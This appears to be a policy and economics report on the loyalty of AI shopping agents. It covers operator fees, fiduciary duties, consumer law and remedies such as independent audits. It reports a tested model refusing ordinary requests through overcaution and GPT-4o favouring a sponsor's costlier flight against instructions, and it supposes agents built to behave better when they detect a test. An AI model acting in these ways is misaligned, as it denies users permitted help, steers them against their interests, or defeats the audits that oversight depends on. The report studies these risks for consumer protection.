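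Language models could make switching easier than it was for earlier services. A rival agent can read a plain-text profile, like the files that users can export from Muse, without needing a special format. But an exported profile leaves out what the operator has learned from other people, and it may lack details that the agent used without writing them down.

A new agent must also be able to get into the user's accounts. *Delegation Rights* (2026) treats this as a question about control of the account, namely whether customers, who already have the right to place orders, may also choose which agent places them. If a store admits only one outside agent, a user who often shops there has little choice of agent, even if their profile transfers perfectly to a new one.

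### Why a bottleneck may not form

An operator's power over sellers disappears if enough of its users can also be reached in other ways. In the grinder example, a seller that charges $100 and pays the dominant agent's fee, f, earns 30 - f on each sale. If it refuses, some share s of the agent's users will still buy the grinder through a rival that charges $2, and the seller earns $28 on each of those sales. The seller therefore pays only if

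f is at most 30 - 28s

If no users would reach the seller without the agent, the agent can charge up to $30. If half would, it can charge up to $16, and if nine in ten would, only $4.80. It can no longer charge the $20 fee once about 36% of users would reach the seller anyway. Sellers are protected from high fees when many users also check another agent, even if those users keep their usual one.

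Trying a second agent is currently easy. Google, Meta, OpenAI and others offer free versions, and a user can give two of them the same request in a minute. ChatGPT sends stores far more visitors than its rivals do, but many of those people still visit stores directly. But people use agents mainly for convenience, so they are unlikely to compare two for every purchase. An agent that already has the user's card and permission to buy could become the only one they use.

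Open protocols also make it easier for new agents to compete. OpenAI and Google have each published rules that let agents and stores exchange orders, so a start-up doesn't need to negotiate separately with every store. But a protocol can't make a store accept an agent or make an agent rank stores fairly. Open standards may not prevent concentration either, since email uses them and a few large companies still handle most people's messages.

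Platforms can respond to open markets by signing exclusive deals. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) studies a platform that buys selected sellers' products and offers them only as a bundle, so that buyers' agents cannot reach those sellers directly. The platform must pay the best sellers more to join, because they have good alternatives. Streaming services already work similarly. An agent can compare their prices, but it can't find a cheaper subscription to a series that only one of them shows.

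For now, few people buy through agents. At the Black Friday figure of one order in 6,150, operators have very little power over most sellers, and a shop can refuse an agent's terms without losing much. Today's low fees are also a poor guide to what operators would charge later, because while agents are little used, a company trying to attract shoppers and stores has good reason to charge less than it could.

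Price comparison by agents could still affect markets before most people use one. Brown and Goolsbee cite a 1999 survey in which only about 5% of internet users had ever researched life insurance online. An 8% to 15% fall in prices seems surprisingly large for so few people, although those who research insurance are probably more likely to buy it. If a similarly small group of agent users compared prices carefully, sellers might have to cut prices for everyone. They would have less reason to do so if those agents all sent their users to whichever shop paid a fee.

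## Duties and designs meant to keep an agent loyal

A person hired to buy for a client would be breaking the law by secretly taking a fee to send that client to a particular shop. The company behind an AI shopping agent generally has no such duty of loyalty to its users. Some consumer groups and lawmakers want to extend the duty to these companies. Other proposals would change how agents earn money, where they run or who tests them.

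### What a human agent owes a client

Someone who buys on a client's behalf owes the client a duty of loyalty. The buyer must put the client's interests first, disclose any conflict of interest and take nothing from the seller without the client's informed consent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, explains that such duties let people trust agents they cannot closely supervise.

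*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because its company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

Courts are strict about secret payments to agents. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that €10 million a consultancy had taken from the seller of a Monte Carlo hotel, while negotiating the purchase for a group of investors, belonged to the investors. An agent generally has to hand over a secret commission even if the client paid a fair price, so the client doesn't have to prove that the money changed the agent's advice. This rule would help users of shopping agents, because a small bias is hard to detect.

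Passing the operator's fees on to the user can also change which item a loyal agent would buy. In the earlier example, item A was worth $6 more to the user than item B, but the operator earned an $8 larger fee on B. If the user received the fees, B would be the better purchase by $2.

### Why operators don't automatically owe it

A court can't hold software to a duty of loyalty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that an AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. They also doubt that courts would treat the agent's operator as the user's legal agent, because the user would have to control the operator directly. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a vacuum cleaner has no control over how OpenAI ranks the options.

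Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April and found that none included a duty of loyalty. In these terms, the companies warn that answers may be wrong, limit their own liability and leave users responsible for relying on the output. Paying for a better plan generally gives users more capacity but doesn't place a stronger duty on the company.

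Greenwood argues that this is a commercial choice, because companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firms' confidential agents. They do so because client communications could otherwise lose their legal protection. Shoppers have much less bargaining power than law firms.

A ruling on car loans suggests how courts might treat disputes over shopping agents. Some British car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that the dealers owed these customers no duty of loyalty, because they were plainly pursuing their own interest in selling cars. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the hidden commission was so large. A store-run agent looks much like the dealers. An outside agent that promises to find its user the best deal may be easier to hold to a higher standard.

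### The Loyal Agents project

Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, and Stanford University are trying to write a duty of loyalty into contracts and test whether agents follow it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* says the aim is for agents to act in the consumer's best interests even when money is involved. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says this includes resisting hidden kickbacks.

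Greenwood wrote a model contract for the project so operators could accept the duty without waiting for a court or a new law. The operator promises to carry out the user's instructions, keep sellers' payments from influencing its recommendations, take reasonable care, stay within the user's limits and disclose conflicts of interest. A separate file holds the limits, such as $200 per purchase and a list of approved sellers. The agent must also give the user a chance to confirm or correct each purchase.

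To test these promises, Greenwood included the duties and limits in the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it 47 scenarios. Simple programs checked for specific behaviours, such as asking for confirmation, and a second model, GPT-4o, judged each reply as a whole. GPT-4o-mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business ones.

All seven failures came from too much caution. For example, the model refused to recommend a restaurant or estimate the value of a 2018 Honda Civic because it applied its limits on purchases to everything else. An operator that fears legal liability might restrict its agent this way on purpose, leaving the user with an agent that is loyal but not very useful.

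The results are much less informative about loyalty, because the program that checks for conflicts of interest applied to only three scenarios. The model passed all three, but a model that gave in to sellers half the time would still pass all three one time in eight. In one scenario, the model was supposed to disclose its links to sellers when recommending televisions, and it passed without clearly disclosing them.

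The model also had no instruction to favour a sponsor. When researchers gave GPT-4o a sponsor and told it to act only in the customer's interest, it still recommended the sponsor's expensive flight 26% of the time. Greenwood acknowledges that the tests don't cover long conversations, attacks through hidden text or incentives from training.

The contract, scenarios and scoring software are free for anyone to use. The project also plans an AI judge that works in simulated and real settings, and a neutral service to rate agents on performance and loyalty, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)*. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Visa among the companies at a project workshop. Attending did not commit the companies to anything, and Greenwood later found no duty of loyalty in the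 consumer terms of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Rules already in force

Operators must follow consumer law regardless of their terms. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In one of the CMA's examples, a comparison service that uses an AI agent to recommend deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers.

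The CMA also published a research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), which warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant". The CMA thinks it is likely unlawful for an agent to steer people in ways that harm their economic interests. Both documents explain existing law, which sets a lower standard than loyalty. For example, a store's agent that openly recommends only that store's televisions does not mislead shoppers, even if a better one costs less elsewhere.

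UK competition law may help outside agents get into stores. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets*, a law firm's briefing, warns that a dominant platform could break the law by favouring its own services or giving rival agents worse access. The CMA can also set special rules for a few very large technology companies. In October 2025 it designated Google's search services for such rules but left out the Gemini assistant for now.

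EU law requires disclosure when a seller has paid for a higher position in search results. It is less clear how this rule applies to an agent that buys one product without showing any results. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans "gatekeepers", very large platforms designated by the European Commission, from unfairly ranking their own products above rivals'. Its definition of ranking includes the prominence a virtual assistant gives to a product.

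The act applies only to the services the Commission names. Its first list, in 2023, included Amazon's marketplace but no virtual assistant. The ban could therefore cover Amazon's assistant if the Commission treats it as part of the marketplace, but it would cover a stand-alone agent like ChatGPT only if the Commission named that agent separately. The act also restricts platforms less when they favor independent sellers that pay for a better position than when they favor their own products.

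The United States has no federal law specifically on AI agents. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but Genasci Smith and colleagues report that its AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated what their products could do. FTC guidelines call for people who endorse a product to disclose payments that might affect their credibility. Nobody yet knows how the FTC would apply this to an agent that buys on its own. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect, with a narrower one focused on transparency.

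State laws on electronic transactions offer another protection. Greenwood notes that a shopper may be able to undo a mistaken purchase if the automated system gave no chance to confirm or correct it. But legislators wrote this rule for people who make mistakes on someone else's system, such as ordering 11 lamps instead of one from an online shop. It may not cover a mistake by the shopper's own agent, and it doesn't help a shopper who confirmed the purchase of a second-best television.

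### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with rules that apply directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

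Two articles concern software that makes contracts for consumers. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, reports that they would cover an agent even if its user approves every purchase. They might also cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, such as one that buys when a price falls to a target. Before first using an agent, a consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

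- approve every contract
- approve only some contracts, for example those above a certain price
- let the agent make contracts alone

The consumer could change the setting at any time. When asking for approval, the agent would have to state the price and identify the seller. According to Dolejš, the articles also include a duty to inform consumers, meant to prevent "double agents".

The three settings would help prevent purchases the user never wanted, but they don't affect which television the agent picks. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the act as a whole still leaves too much responsibility with users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether it would protect people well when AI agents are involved.

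In the United States, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that providers would register with the FTC and meet basic privacy and security standards. The draft would also ban agents from benefiting their provider "to the detriment of the user". Whether a purchase harmed the user would depend largely on what a court compared it with. Item B leaves the user $6 worse off than item A but $34 better off than buying nothing, so an operator could argue that B did no harm.

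Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a fuller set of duties. Operators and the developers of their models would have to disclose commercial links that could influence an agent's choices, and could not steer users to their own products or partners at the users' expense. They would need users' consent before using data from a purchase for any other purpose, and explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions. Congress would start with fields such as health care and finance, so the duties might not cover agents that buy ordinary goods at first.

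A duty of loyalty would be hard to enforce because users rarely see a breach and lose little each time. If an agent overcharges a million people by $5 each, none of them has much reason to sue. For this reason, Genasci Smith and colleagues want operators to report harmful incidents to the FTC as well. A regulator with the records would still have to decide which product was best for the user, and ChatGPT often recommends different products when someone repeats a question. A ban on undisclosed fees would be much easier to enforce than a duty to find the best product.

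### Changing how the agent earns money

Operators could adopt several other remedies without a new legal duty.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed fees | Hidden sponsorship | More for the user to read |
| Equal fees from all sellers | Biased choice | Income from sellers willing to pay more |
| Subscription | Biased choice | The user's money |
| Agent on the user's own device | Operator's access to the profile | A powerful device or a weaker model |
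| Portable profile | Lock-in | A common format and new privacy risks |
| Verified identity for agents | Blocked access | Registration and security checks |
| Outside audits | Bias that users can't see | Thousands of test purchases |

Disclosing fees is inexpensive, but it may do little to change people's choices. In the eBook experiment, more than half of the readers chose a sponsored book despite a warning and labels. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and who can go elsewhere. A better notice might show the user that the agent earns $18 on this television and that a shop that pays no fee sells the same one for $10 less, though few operators would volunteer this information.

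Equal fees remove an agent's reason to prefer one paying seller to another. The fee has to be the same in dollars, because a 3% fee would earn the agent $18 on a $600 television and $12 on a $400 one. A flat fee of $5 would work for televisions but would make many cheap goods unprofitable to sell. Sellers that refuse to pay are the hardest problem. If they stay in the results, the agent again earns more from some sellers than others, but if the operator drops them, the user may miss the best offer. Sellers could also pay for influence in other ways, such as buying advertisements from the operator.

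A subscription avoids these problems as long as the operator takes no other money. At $20 a month, someone who makes 50 purchases a year through the agent breaks even only if its loyalty is worth an average of $4.80 per purchase. Britain's experience with financial advice suggests that some people would go without rather than pay. Britain banned investment companies from paying commissions to advisers from the end of 2012, and a government review later found that many people with small savings could not get affordable advice. AI advice is much cheaper to provide, but many users will still see a free agent that takes fees from sellers as a better deal.

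People may refuse to pay for a loyal agent even when it would be worth the money, because they can't check that it is loyal. Suppose a loyal agent saves its user $250 a year compared with a biased one, and its operator gives up $150 a year in fees. Both would gain from a yearly subscription of $200. But if only half of the agents that claim to be loyal really are, a user who can't tell them apart would expect to save $125 and would pay no more than that. The honest operator can't cover its lost income at that price, so it may leave the market to the dishonest ones. The economist George Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market in 1970.

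### Giving users more control

An agent on the user's own computer can keep the preference profile there, so the operator can't study it for ways to sell more. Stores may also find it harder to use hacking law to block such an agent, as the ruling on Comet suggests. But the user needs a machine that can run a capable model. If that adds $1,000 to the machine's price and it lasts four years, the extra cost is $250 a year.

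The main objection is that running an agent on the user's own computer doesn't make it loyal. A company could train the model to favor its partners before installing it, and the agent would still depend on outside search results.

Portable profiles are meant to reduce lock-in. The CMA describes the ability to move data as a condition for competitive markets and warns that people may find it hard to take an agent's memory with them. In the earlier example, if an exported profile let a new agent learn a user's preferences from 10 purchases instead of 40, switching would pay off in about five months instead of 19.

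EU data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they have provided, but this generally excludes what a company has inferred from it. A rule that covered inferences would make switching easier, but it would also make it easier to give a careless operator years of private information. With an agent like Muse, that could include notes about friends who never consented. Portability also doesn't help users who don't realise their agent is biased.

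Stores might admit more outside agents if they could verify them. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose digital credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has allowed it to do. NIST, the US standards agency, began work on standards for agents in February 2026. Credentials would address Amazon's complaint that agents hide their identity. They would also make agents easier to block, so they would help shoppers most if stores had to admit agents that met the standard. Registration could also burden people who run their own agents.

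### Auditing agents from outside

Users can't verify an agent's loyalty themselves, but an outside auditor could do it for them by varying the operator's fees in a mock store, much as ACES varied prices and positions.

Suppose the auditor offers an agent two identical televisions, and the operator earns $8 more from the second. If the agent picks each one half the time when the second costs $2 more, it is giving a $2 loss for the user the same weight as an $8 gain for the operator, so λ in the earlier formula is 2/8, or 0.25. A loyal agent would nearly always pick the cheaper one. To run this test, the auditor has to know what each seller pays the operator, so the operator must cooperate or the law must require it to share its contracts.

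Such tests need not be expensive. ACES showed each model nearly 4,000 pages, which would cost about $400 if each purchase used 10 cents of computing. Running tests of that size every month for 20 agents on 10 types of product would cost about $960,000 a year. An operator that charges a 4% fee earns that much from $24 million of sales. The tests would need to be monthly because agents' instructions and models change often.

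The most serious objection is that an agent might behave better during the test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce emissions when they detected a laboratory test, and an operator could similarly program its agent to recognise a mock store. Even without cheating, a mock store would not reveal a bias towards real partners. Auditors would also have to send ordinary requests to the live agent, without identifying themselves, and compare its choices before and after a real shop starts paying the operator.

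Someone also has to pay the auditors. If operators pay them, an auditor that reports bias may lose a customer. Critics blamed a similar arrangement for the generous grades that credit-rating agencies gave to bad mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Consumer Reports is more independent than most judges because it buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising, though it does earn commissions when readers buy through some of the links on its website.
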